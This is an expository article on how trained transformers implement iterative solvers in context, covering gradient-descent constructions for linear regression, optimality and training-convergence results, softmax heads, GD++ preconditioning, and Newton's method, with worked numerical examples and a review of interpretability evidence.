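# Transformers that learn classical iterative solvers: gradient descent, dual gradient descent and temporal-difference learning

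## How a trained network can contain a solver, and how one is identified

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turns each item of a sequence into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. An iterative solver is a method from numerical mathematics that starts from a rough answer and repeatedly applies the same kind of correction. The best-known example is gradient descent, which moves an estimate step by step in the direction that lowers its error. Since 2022, researchers have trained small transformers on mathematical problems, from fitting a line through data to sorting numbers, and then examined the layers to see whether they carry out the steps of such a solver without having been programmed to.

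During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, to reduce the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one. This objective does not specify a method for finding the answer. The researchers then freeze the weights and present a problem that was not in the training data, and the network's answer is about right. The weights cannot contain that answer, so they must contain some way of working it out from the examples in the input. Solving a new problem this way, with the weights fixed, is called in-context learning.

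Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, from the outside, such a network behaves like any ordinary learning algorithm, taking in data and returning predictions. By that standard, least squares is also an in-context learner. The network is unusual only in that its algorithm was itself produced by optimisation. Good answers on new problems guarantee that the network contains some procedure, but not that the procedure is iterative or a known algorithm.

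### The common experiment

Most of the studies use a design that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. Take linear regression. A program draws a hidden vector w at random, draws n inputs x₁ to xₙ, and gives each the label yᵢ = w·xᵢ. It draws one more input, the query xₙ₊₁, and holds back the label. Everything goes into a prompt matrix with one column per example:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | … | Example n | Query |
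|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x₁ | x₂ | … | xₙ | xₙ₊₁ |
| Label | y₁ | y₂ | … | yₙ | 0 |

The zero is a placeholder. After the last layer, that slot holds the network's prediction (with its sign flipped in some papers). Training minimises the average of (prediction − w·xₙ₊₁)² over random draws of the whole problem.

Each training step uses a new batch of problems, so no problem recurs and memorising answers doesn't help. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) trains this way, mostly on problems with ten examples, ten-dimensional inputs and no noise. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) also uses new problems at every step. Some studies score more than the final query. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), the network predicts each label from the examples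 before it, so one prompt of 40 pairs also tests it on every shorter dataset. The test problems are newly drawn from the same distribution and often, as a harder check, from a different one, for instance with larger inputs.

Two kinds of learning are easy to confuse here. Training changes the weights over many thousands of steps, usually by a form of gradient descent. The other kind happens within one forward pass, a single run from input to output, and the studies examine which algorithm it follows.

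### Attention, and the prompt matrix as a running state

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between columns. For each column, the layer uses an inner product to compute a score against every other column. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds the columns together using these weights.

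Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores. In the notation of Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, it reads

Attn(Z) = P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z).

Here Z is the prompt matrix, Q determines how the columns score one another, P determines what they pass on, and M is a fixed mask that stops the query column from serving as an example. Z occurs three times, so the output is a cubic polynomial in the input, and a layer can be worked through with ordinary algebra. But this simplified model is less like real language models, which keep the softmax and also have feed-forward blocks and normalisation between the attention steps.

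The layer does not overwrite the matrix. A residual connection adds the layer's output to what was already there:

Zₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + (1/n) Attn(Zₜ).

Gradient descent with step size η has the same shape:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (gradient of the error at wₜ).

In both, the next state is the current state plus a correction computed from it. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed, before transformers existed, that successive layers refine the same set of estimates rather than each computing a new representation. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gave a reason for this. If a layer adds a small correction F to its state, the training loss changes by roughly F times the slope of the loss at that state, so training favours corrections in directions that lower the loss.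 However, this argument concerns the loss of an image classifier, whereas a solver as meant here must work on a problem given in the input.

The "state plus correction" form alone proves very little, because one can write any sequence of states that way by defining each correction as the difference between consecutive states. The sequence counts as an iteration only if the corrections all follow one rule. A looped transformer meets this condition by design because its layers all share one set of weights. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so one has to test whether the rule stays the same from layer to layer, perhaps with a changing step size.

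There is also an apparent misfit. Gradient descent updates w, and the prompt matrix has no slot for w. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, stress this point: a transformer turns data into data, without direct access to any parameters. But the data can carry w implicitly. Let the label row hold only the part of each label that the current guess fails to explain, rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ, and let the query's slot hold −w·xₙ₊₁. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, write the matrix out in this form. One gradient step on the squared error changes w by (η/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ. The label entry of column j therefore falls by

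(η/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ),

which is a sum over the examples, weighted by inner products between columns. Linear attention computes sums of exactly this kind, and w itself never has to appear.

A tiny case makes it concrete. Take two examples with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, so that the hidden w is 2, and a query of 3, whose right answer is 6. With η = 0.2 the label row develops like this:

| After layer | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query | Implied w |
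|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 |

With its sign flipped, the query entry takes the values 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Each layer performs one iteration, which halves the remaining error.

### Three claims to keep apart

"This transformer implements gradient descent" can mean three different things.

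Saying that a network contains a solver can mean that suitable weights exist. Researchers usually prove this by construction, writing the weights down and checking that the network then carries out the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues say that their constructions bound the size of network that suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each method. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise describes such results as concerning what a network can represent before training is considered.

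It can mean, more strongly, that those weights minimise the training loss. This does not follow from their existence, because other weights might predict better on average, for example by exploiting regularities in how the problems are drawn. Ahn and colleagues address this question by analysing the loss as a function of the weights. No other weights have a lower loss than those at a global minimum, but a critical point only requires the gradient to be zero, so better weights may exist elsewhere. Showing that weights are optimal among those with a prescribed pattern is also a weaker result than showing that they are optimal among all weights.

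It can also mean that training reaches such weights. Because the loss is not convex, an optimiser may get stuck or settle on different weights. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate question and study it for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Theorems about gradient flow apply to this idealisation, whereas experiments show what happens in real training, but only for the runs performed. An algorithm is usually called emergent when training produces it without anyone building it in or training the network to imitate it.

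Even when weights that implement a solver exist, training may not find them in practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that its existence proofs overestimate what training can achieve on some tasks. Another example is deciding whether two points in a road network are connected. A transformer could solve this properly by multiplying matrices that record which points are neighbours, or it could guess from how many neighbours each point has. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) treat which method it learns as a question about training data, separate from what the architecture can express.

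Gatmiry and colleagues make all three claims about one looped architecture, each under more restrictive assumptions than the last. The claim that the weights exist requires almost no assumptions. The claim about the minimum requires Gaussian inputs and enough examples, and the claim about training requires the simplest Gaussian inputs and a particular starting point.

### Kinds of evidence

A construction shows only that weights implementing the algorithm exist. Its size still matters, because if the algorithm fits into one layer, a researcher can compare the hand-written weights directly with those of a trained layer.

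Comparing the trained weights with the hand-written ones gives the strongest simple evidence that training found the solver. But different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling P and halving Q leaves the output unchanged. von Oswald and colleagues correct for such rescaling and then average the two sets of weights. If the averaged network still predicts equally well, the two sets are closely related. A mismatch is harder to interpret. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer could run plain gradient descent but look disordered inside, because it stores its estimates in a coordinate system that rotates from layer to layer.

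When researchers can't interpret the weights, they compare the network's behaviour with that of candidate algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues measure the squared difference between the network's predictions and each algorithm's, and they also fit a linear function to the network's predictions to recover the w it uses. Sensitivities, the derivatives of a prediction with respect to the inputs, give finer detail. For a linear predictor, the derivative with respect to the query is the implied w, and the derivatives with respect to the examples show how much each one affects the prediction.

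None of these tests can tell correct methods apart on an easy problem, because they all give the same answer. The tests work only where the methods give different answers, as they do when there are too few examples to determine w, when the labels are noisy, when the inputs lie outside the training range, or when the network has too few layers to finish converging.

Two networks can give the same answers while using different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Both turn the numbers a and b into points on a circle, at angles ka and kb for a fixed frequency k. The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates and gets the angle of the sum from the identity cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb) = cos(k(a+b)). The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle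 along the line of the half-way angle. It then doubles that angle, which requires absolute values but no multiplication of the two inputs. Each algorithm then scores every possible answer c. The Clock's score is cos(k(a+b−c)). *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the Pizza's score as the same expression times |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. That factor does not depend on c, so unless it is zero both scores peak at the same c (and networks use several frequencies, so a zero at one of them need not matter). The algorithms therefore can't be told apart by their answers alone, but they can be by their scores, because the Pizza's vary with a − b.

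Comparing the network's prediction after each layer with the solver's successive estimates narrows down the possible solvers further. In the small regression above, the error halves at each step, whereas a second-order method such as Newton's, which uses curvature, would roughly double the number of correct digits per step once it was close. The speed of convergence can therefore separate methods that end at the same answer. But two errors can shrink at the same rate while the underlying estimates differ, and a researcher who is free to choose which solver step corresponds to which layer has some room to make the curves fit.

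A probe is a small model trained to read one of the solver's working quantities, such as the current w, from the network's activations, the numbers inside it during a run. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms. A powerful probe may even calculate the quantity itself, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also discusses. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues train a second network on problems where w never changes, so that it has nothing to infer from the examples, and check whether the probe does worse on that network.

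Causal interventions test whether the network uses the values it encodes. The researcher overwrites an activation in the middle of a run, lets the remaining layers continue, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Probing does not provide such a prediction. In the regression table, suppose the researcher changes the two example entries after layer 1 from 1 and 2 back to their original values, 2 and 4. If the layers perform gradient descent on those entries, the query entry should next move from −3 to −6 instead of to −4.5.

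The weak point in testing whether a network runs an algorithm is the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, which the researcher has to choose. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, nearly any network passes the test for nearly any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) find in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that competing explanations can pass even strict tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who claims a network runs a particular algorithm therefore needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. The formal theory behind these tests also treats an explanation as either right or wrong. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a difficulty because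 many explanations are only partly right. A solver that a network follows only approximately is one such explanation.

Most of these methods need a known algorithm to compare the network against, but algorithm extraction can work without one. In their 2025 paper, Lutz and colleagues remove attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), set small weights to zero, group the remaining values into clusters, and look for patterns in how the weights scale from layer to layer. They check along the way that the predictions do not get worse. Once the weights are simple enough, multiplying out the layer gives an explicit update rule, which they run beside the network, comparing its matrix with the network's after every layer. The 2026 paper adds an earlier step, randomly shuffling the coordinates inside each layer during training so that the network cannot learn its method in an arbitrary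 coordinate system. This produces a second network, trained under a constraint that the original did not have. The rule therefore describes the original only to the extent that the two networks' predictions and sensitivities agree, which must be tested separately.

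## Linear regression with one attention layer: a single step of gradient descent

Linear regression was the first problem on which researchers looked for a solver inside a trained transformer. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer network, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict labels y = w·x for inputs with 20 coordinates. They divided its squared error by 20, so that always predicting zero would give an average error of 1. Least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples, determines w exactly from 20 examples. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

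Memorisation cannot explain these results. The training data contained 32 million different vectors w, but even the best of them would leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 vectors, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5, the network still did about as well. They also computed the network's implied w from the derivative of its output with respect to the query. With 20 or more examples, this vector pointed almost exactly in the direction of the true w. With fewer examples, many vectors fit the data, and the implied w pointed along the part of the true w that the examples determine. Least squares gives the same answer when it selects the shortest vector that fits.

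Several methods lead to the least-squares answer, and by the end of 2022 Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. were investigating which one transformers use. Both groups considered gradient descent.

### One gradient step written as attention

Gradient descent needs a starting guess, and the simplest is w = 0. For the average squared error

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

the gradient is (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 this equals −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives

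w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

and the prediction for the query is

w₁·xₙ₊₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·xₙ₊₁).

This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query. A linear attention layer computes it if the scores are inner products of inputs and each column passes on its label. In the notation Attn(Z) = P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z), the weights that achieve this are

Q = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ] and P = [ 0 0 ; 0 −η ],

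where a semicolon starts a new row, I is the identity matrix for the d input coordinates, and the last row and column belong to the label. Q ignores the labels when it compares columns. P drops the inputs and multiplies the label by −η. The minus sign leaves the unexplained part of each label for the next layer. With only one layer, one can equally use +η and read the prediction off directly.

von Oswald and colleagues published this construction. The one by Akyürek and colleagues is longer. It needs several layers for a gradient step on a single example, because each layer performs only one elementary operation, such as copying numbers between columns or multiplying them. From the same operations they also built a network for ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty on the size of w. It updates an inverse matrix one example at a time, and its width has to grow with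 d² instead of d. von Oswald and colleagues remarked that it is unclear whether training would find weights like these, whereas they could compare their own one-layer construction with a trained layer.

Here is the one-layer version on a small problem. The examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with label 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1, and the query is (1, 1). The hidden w is (2, −1), so the right answer is 1. Let η = 1. Both inputs have inner product 1 with the query, and the layer predicts

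½ × (2 × 1 + (−1) × 1) = 0.5.

The layer also updates the examples' labels. Each input has inner product 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so both labels halve, to 1 and −0.5. These are the errors that remain at w₁ = (1, −0.5). A second identical layer uses them to add ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 to the prediction, bringing it to 0.75.

With η = 2, a single step would have reached the right answer, but only because these two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. For general inputs, no step size reaches it in one step. The exact solution requires inverting the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which one linear attention layer cannot do. At best, the layer can use a step size that works well on average over the training problems.

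### Trained layers compared with the construction

To test whether training finds this step, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on their noiseless ten-dimensional problems, with input coordinates between −1 and 1. They compared it with one gradient step from w = 0, using the η that gave the lowest average loss on 10,000 problems. Only η was fitted for gradient descent, while training could adjust every entry of the layer's matrices.

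On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer and the hand-written one had the same loss. Their individual predictions and implied vectors w were nearly equal. After the correction for rescaling, the trained matrices looked like the hand-written ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss.

They also tested inputs from outside the training range. When they widened the range, the fitted η became too large, so gradient descent overshot and its loss rose steeply. The trained layer's loss rose in the same way. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layer's output is cubic in the prompt matrix. Multiplying all the inputs, and therefore the labels, by α multiplies the prediction by α³ whatever the weights are, while the correct answer grows only by a factor of α. Zhang and colleagues derive the same excess factor of α² for their trained layer and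 note that least squares does not have this problem. Changing the shape of the input distribution is a fairer test, and the layer and the gradient step also behaved almost identically with normal, exponential and Laplace inputs.

von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had only ever trained for a single pass. Both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. With every correction scaled down to 0.75 of its size, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps. Together with the match in the weights, this makes a strong case that the layer performs the gradient step and does not just imitate its answers on familiar problems.

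The match depends on the input format, in which every column holds an input together with its label. Related items in language usually appear separately, so the researchers put inputs and labels in alternating columns and trained two attention layers. The loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two. Just before it fell, the first layer's output for each column became sensitive to the neighbouring column. They take this to mean that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second performs the step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax. They describe these findings as preliminary.

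### What the deeper networks compute

A single gradient step does not explain the 12-layer network of 2022. One of the simple methods that Garg and colleagues compared with the network estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. This is one gradient step from zero with η = 1, and its error was far larger than the network's.

Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm a transformer matches best depends on its depth. They trained standard transformers, with softmax and feed-forward blocks, on eight-dimensional problems without noise. They then compared the transformers' predictions with those of candidate algorithms on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where the algorithms disagree. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although the match was still poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest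 to least squares. The squared difference between the 16-layer network's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

When the labels were noisy, the large network's predictions instead matched ridge regression. The best-fitting penalty was the noise variance divided by the variance of the entries of w, which is also the penalty that gives the lowest possible average error. A large enough network therefore approaches the best predictions for the problems it trained on, but this alone is little evidence of how it computes them.

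To study how the network solves these problems, they trained probes on a network that solved four-dimensional ones. The probes could recover Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is the w after one gradient step apart from the step size, from about layer 7, and the least-squares w from around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network seems to store both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions. Probes were significantly worse at recovering Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from a control network whose training problems all had the same w.

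We would expect this order from a network that first forms this sum and then corrects it. But the closed-form solution of least squares and the ridge-regression construction also start from Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the probes do not distinguish gradient descent from these alternatives. For networks with several linear attention layers, the evidence points more specifically to a modified gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++.

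### Why one step is the best that a single layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains why a layer trained only on prediction error ends up with this step. The paper considers a single-head linear attention layer and assumes that the entries of the inputs and of w are independent standard normal variables and that the labels have normal noise. Under these assumptions, every choice of weights that minimizes the loss makes the layer predict by taking one gradient step from zero. Ahn and colleagues independently proved a very similar theorem the same year.

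The proof starts from the best estimate of w given the examples, which here is the ridge-regression estimate ŵ. The layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between ŵ and the w that the layer implicitly uses. The layer cannot match ŵ, because that would require a matrix inverse. Mahankali and colleagues show that replacing ŵ in this formula with a suitable multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ changes only the constant.

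Two symmetries make this possible. Reversing the signs of w and the noise reverses all the labels and is just as likely, so every term with an odd number of label factors averages to zero. Rotating all the inputs does not change their distribution, so no direction can play a special role. What is left of ŵ, as far as this layer can track it, is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The layer can produce that multiple exactly, and its loss is lowest when it does. The multiple is

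E[ŵ·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ] / E[‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖²],

where E denotes the average over problems. This is the coefficient one would get by regressing ŵ on the sum.

Without noise, and in the convention that divides by n, the best step size simplifies to n/(n + d + 1), which Zhang and colleagues also obtain as the endpoint of training. For two inputs in two dimensions, as in the worked example, it is only 0.4. Randomly drawn inputs are often long or nearly parallel, and a larger step would overshoot on those problems. With the best step size, the remaining error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always answering zero. For 20 dimensions and 40 examples this is 21/61, or about 0.34. The 12-layer network reached 0.0006 on problems of this size, so its additional layers remove nearly all of the error that one layer leaves.

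The optimal algorithm depends on the input distribution. If the inputs xᵢ have covariance Σ, so that they vary more in some directions than in others, and w has covariance Σ⁻¹, the optimal layer multiplies each xᵢ by Σ⁻¹ before taking its inner product with the query. This is a preconditioned gradient step. The layer learns Σ⁻¹ during training and stores it in its weights instead of computing it from the prompt, so the method relies partly on knowledge of the training data.

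Changing the labels matters much less. Mahankali and colleagues also consider labels generated by a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, whose distribution has the same two symmetries. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, possibly with a different step size. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot exploit more complicated structure in the labels. This makes the original finding somewhat less surprising, because a linear attention layer has few ways of using its examples, and a gradient step is the best of them even when the underlying problem is not linear.

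### Whether training gets there

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches these optimal weights even though the loss is not convex. Their proof relies on an inequality that bounds the excess loss by the squared size of the gradient. The gradient can therefore vanish only where the loss is at its minimum, so gradient flow cannot get stuck elsewhere.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It applies to the average loss over infinitely many training prompts, with normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels. The starting weights must be small, and they must already be zero wherever the construction's weights are zero. Gradient flow keeps those entries at zero, so the proof shows how the remaining entries reach the right values but not how the pattern of zeros could develop from random weights.

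In the limit, the part of Q that compares inputs is proportional to Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I.

Λ is the covariance of the inputs, tr Λ is the sum of its diagonal entries, and N is the number of examples in a training prompt. For long training prompts, this expression approaches Λ⁻¹, the preconditioner from before. The extra terms shorten the step to suit prompts of length N, and they stay in the weights when the layer receives a prompt of a different length M. Leaving aside factors that depend on the dimension and the covariance, the error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N². The 1/N² term remains however many examples the trained layer is given.

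Varying the covariance from prompt to prompt during training does not teach a single layer to adapt, because the layer can store only one fixed preconditioner. Zhang and colleagues analyze a case where each coordinate's variance is drawn from an exponential distribution. Even with very long prompts, the trained layer's predictions average only a third of the correct value. In their experiments, GPT-2-style networks did better, especially after training on varied covariances, but were still less accurate than least squares when the variances were nine times as large as in training.

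### Softmax attention

A softmax layer cannot copy the construction exactly, because its attention weights are always positive and sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head failed to match a gradient step, but two heads came close. They suggested that the second head subtracts an error the first introduces.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed this into a detailed account in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained one softmax attention layer, starting from ordinary random weights, on prompts with 40 noisy examples in five dimensions. Early in training, some heads stayed close to zero and contributed nothing, while all the others developed the pattern of the construction. These experiments show the step that the convergence theorem for linear attention leaves out, but they don't prove it, and they use softmax rather than linear attention.

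With this pattern, two numbers describe a head. Its scores are ω times the inner products of the inputs, and it multiplies the resulting weighted average of the labels by μ. When ω is small, the attention weight on example i is close to (1/n)(1 + ω(xᵢ − x̄)·xₙ₊₁), where x̄ is the average input. The head's output is then approximately

μȳ + (μω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·xₙ₊₁,

with ȳ the average label. The second term is a gradient step of size μω, except that the average input has been subtracted, which is why He and colleagues call it debiased. The first term does not depend on the query at all and only adds error.

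In a single head, the approximation is good when ω is small, but μ must then be large to keep the step at a useful size, which magnifies the unwanted term μȳ. Trained single heads converged to a compromise, with ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42. With an ω this large, the head gives more weight to examples that resemble the query and acts as a kernel regressor, which predicts by averaging the labels of similar examples.

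Two heads avoid the compromise. After training, one had ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5, and the other had ω ≈ −0.13 and μ ≈ −3.5. Their gradient steps add because μω is positive in both, and the μȳ terms cancel because μ has opposite signs. The combined step size is about 2 × 0.13 × 3.5 = 0.91. The formula for a noiseless linear layer gives 40/46, or about 0.87, so the two kinds of attention have nearly the same step size.

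Two heads predicted better than one, but adding more did not improve predictions. A layer with four heads learned the same predictor as a layer with two, using one positive head, two negative heads that together acted as one, and one inactive head. Extra heads therefore do not add gradient steps. When the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, the layer learned a preconditioned step, as linear attention does.

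Softmax attention has the practical advantage of adjusting automatically to the number of examples, because its weights always sum to one, and its error kept falling on prompts longer than those in training. Linear attention needs a separately supplied factor of 1/n to make the same adjustment.

Proofs about training with softmax still lag behind these experiments. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) rely on the fact that the softmax average of the inputs becomes an exactly linear function of the query when the inputs are normally distributed and the prompt is very long. This happens because weighting a normal distribution by an exponential only shifts its mean. They note that Boursier and Boyer used the same property in 2026 to analyse in-context regression with a single layer and a finite amount of training data.

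Goel and colleagues prove convergence for any number of softmax layers trained together, the first such proof that does not simplify the softmax. Their proof requires a modified form of gradient descent and restricts which linear maps the network may learn. All the labels also come from one fixed linear map, which the network can store in its weights. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network that must solve a new regression problem in every prompt.

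## Linear regression with many layers: gradient descent or Newton's method

A network with several attention layers could take one gradient step per layer. But the networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained generally predicted better than gradient descent with the same number of steps, even when its step sizes were tuned. Data on which gradient descent does badly can help show how much a faster method could improve on it.

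In a simple example, the inputs have two uncorrelated features, of typical sizes 1 and 0.1. The matrix S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is then diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so its condition number is 100. The hidden w is (1, 1), and there is no noise. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the matching entry of S. With η = 1 and a starting estimate of (0, 0), the first weight is right after one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step. The estimate is (1, 0.01) after one step, (1, 0.10) after ten and (1, 0.63) after 100. It takes 459 steps to reach (1, 0.99). A larger η helps little, because the first weight diverges once η exceeds 2. Even the best fixed step size, about 1.98, needs 231 steps to bring both errors below 1%.

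In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number of S. A 12-layer network that took one plain step per layer would make little progress on this problem, yet trained networks of that depth can solve similar problems.

### A correction stored in the weights

If the second feature is always ten times smaller, there is an easy remedy. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of S, which has entries 1 and 100, gives (1, 1) in a single step. A single layer already learns to store such a preconditioner in its weights. Ahn and colleagues study networks that leave the inputs unchanged from layer to layer but can hold any matrix Aₜ in the part of Q that compares inputs. The layers then compute exactly

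wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − Aₜ · (gradient at wₜ),

which is gradient descent with a separate preconditioner in each layer.

Their results about the training loss are weaker for deeper networks. For two layers, with equally scaled inputs and symmetric matrices Aₜ, they prove that the loss has a global minimum where both matrices are diagonal, so each coordinate has its own step size. For any number of layers, they consider inputs with covariance Σ and hidden vectors with covariance Σ⁻¹. Among weights where every Aₜ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero, so some of these weights are essentially critical points, though not necessarily global minima.

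Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on five-dimensional inputs with variance 1 in three directions, 1/4 in another and 1/16 in the last. Starting from random matrices, all three Aₜ converged to multiples of Σ⁻¹, and the loss fell almost to zero. The matrices came no closer to multiples of the identity, so the networks were not running plain gradient descent. But the researchers had fixed which weights were zero before training, which already guaranteed some kind of preconditioned gradient descent, so training only had to find the right matrices.

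A stored preconditioner works only if the scales are the same in every prompt. If the small feature points in a random direction in each prompt, the inputs averaged over prompts vary equally in all directions, so Σ⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity and provides no correction. The network then has to work out the correction from the examples in the prompt.

### GD++: transforming the inputs as well

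Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper networks do this. In the construction for plain gradient descent, one block of P is zero, which leaves the inputs unchanged. Their modified construction keeps Q and fills that block with −γI:

P = [ −γI 0 ; 0 −η ].

The same attention head now does two things. It updates the labels by a gradient step as before, and it changes every input, including the query, to

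xⱼ − (γ/n) Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ) = (I − γS) xⱼ.

This is GD++. In a direction where S has eigenvalue λ, the inputs shrink by a factor of 1 − γλ, so the eigenvalue becomes

λ(1 − γλ)².

Large eigenvalues shrink a lot and small ones hardly change. In the example, γ = 1/3 reduces the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 to 0.444 and 0.0099, which lowers the condition number from 100 to 45. The next layer computes S from the transformed inputs and, with γ = 0.75, lowers the condition number to 20. These results don't depend on the direction of the small feature.

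The examples and the query all go through the same transformation, so the network can still predict the right label. If M is the combined transformation so far, a gradient step on the inputs Mxᵢ has the same effect on predictions as a step on the original inputs with preconditioner M². GD++ is therefore also preconditioned gradient descent, but with a preconditioner that it computes from the prompt. (Lutz and colleagues later reinterpreted it as a case of EAGLE, a rule they extracted from networks trained on matrix completion.)

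The evidence that training finds GD++ is strongest for a small looped network, in which von Oswald and colleagues applied one layer twice. This network predicted better than two steps of gradient descent and matched two steps of GD++ with tuned η and γ. Averaging its trained weights with the hand-written ones also produced a network that worked, as it had for a single layer. For a network with five separate layers, they had to tune η and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The network's predictions then agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++, but averaging the weights increased the loss. The evidence that the five-layer network learned GD++ therefore comes from its behavior, including on inputs outside the training range.

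The trained values of γ also make sense. In looped networks trained on prompts with 25 examples, γ was 0.099, in units that leave out the division by n. This is almost as high as γ can safely go. Over 10,000 problems, transforming the inputs with this γ brought the condition numbers close to 1, but they rose steeply when γ was above 0.1, because the transformation turns an eigenvalue of 1/γ into zero and that direction is lost.

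Ahn and colleagues extended their analysis to layers that can also transform the inputs. They again found near-critical points where each Aₜ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, combined with an input transformation like the one above. When Σ is the identity, the resulting algorithm is GD++. Three-layer networks converged to weights of this form, with step sizes that grew from the first layer to the last. This would be expected if later layers receive better-conditioned inputs and can safely take larger steps.

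### The case for Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that standard transformers use a second-order method, and compare them with the iterative version of Newton's method. The least-squares solution is w = S⁻¹b, where b = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Iterative Newton approaches the inverse through a series of matrices:

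Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = Mₖb.

If Mₖ is the inverse of S, the formula leaves it unchanged. Let Eₖ = I − MₖS be the error. Substituting the formula gives Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ², so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001.

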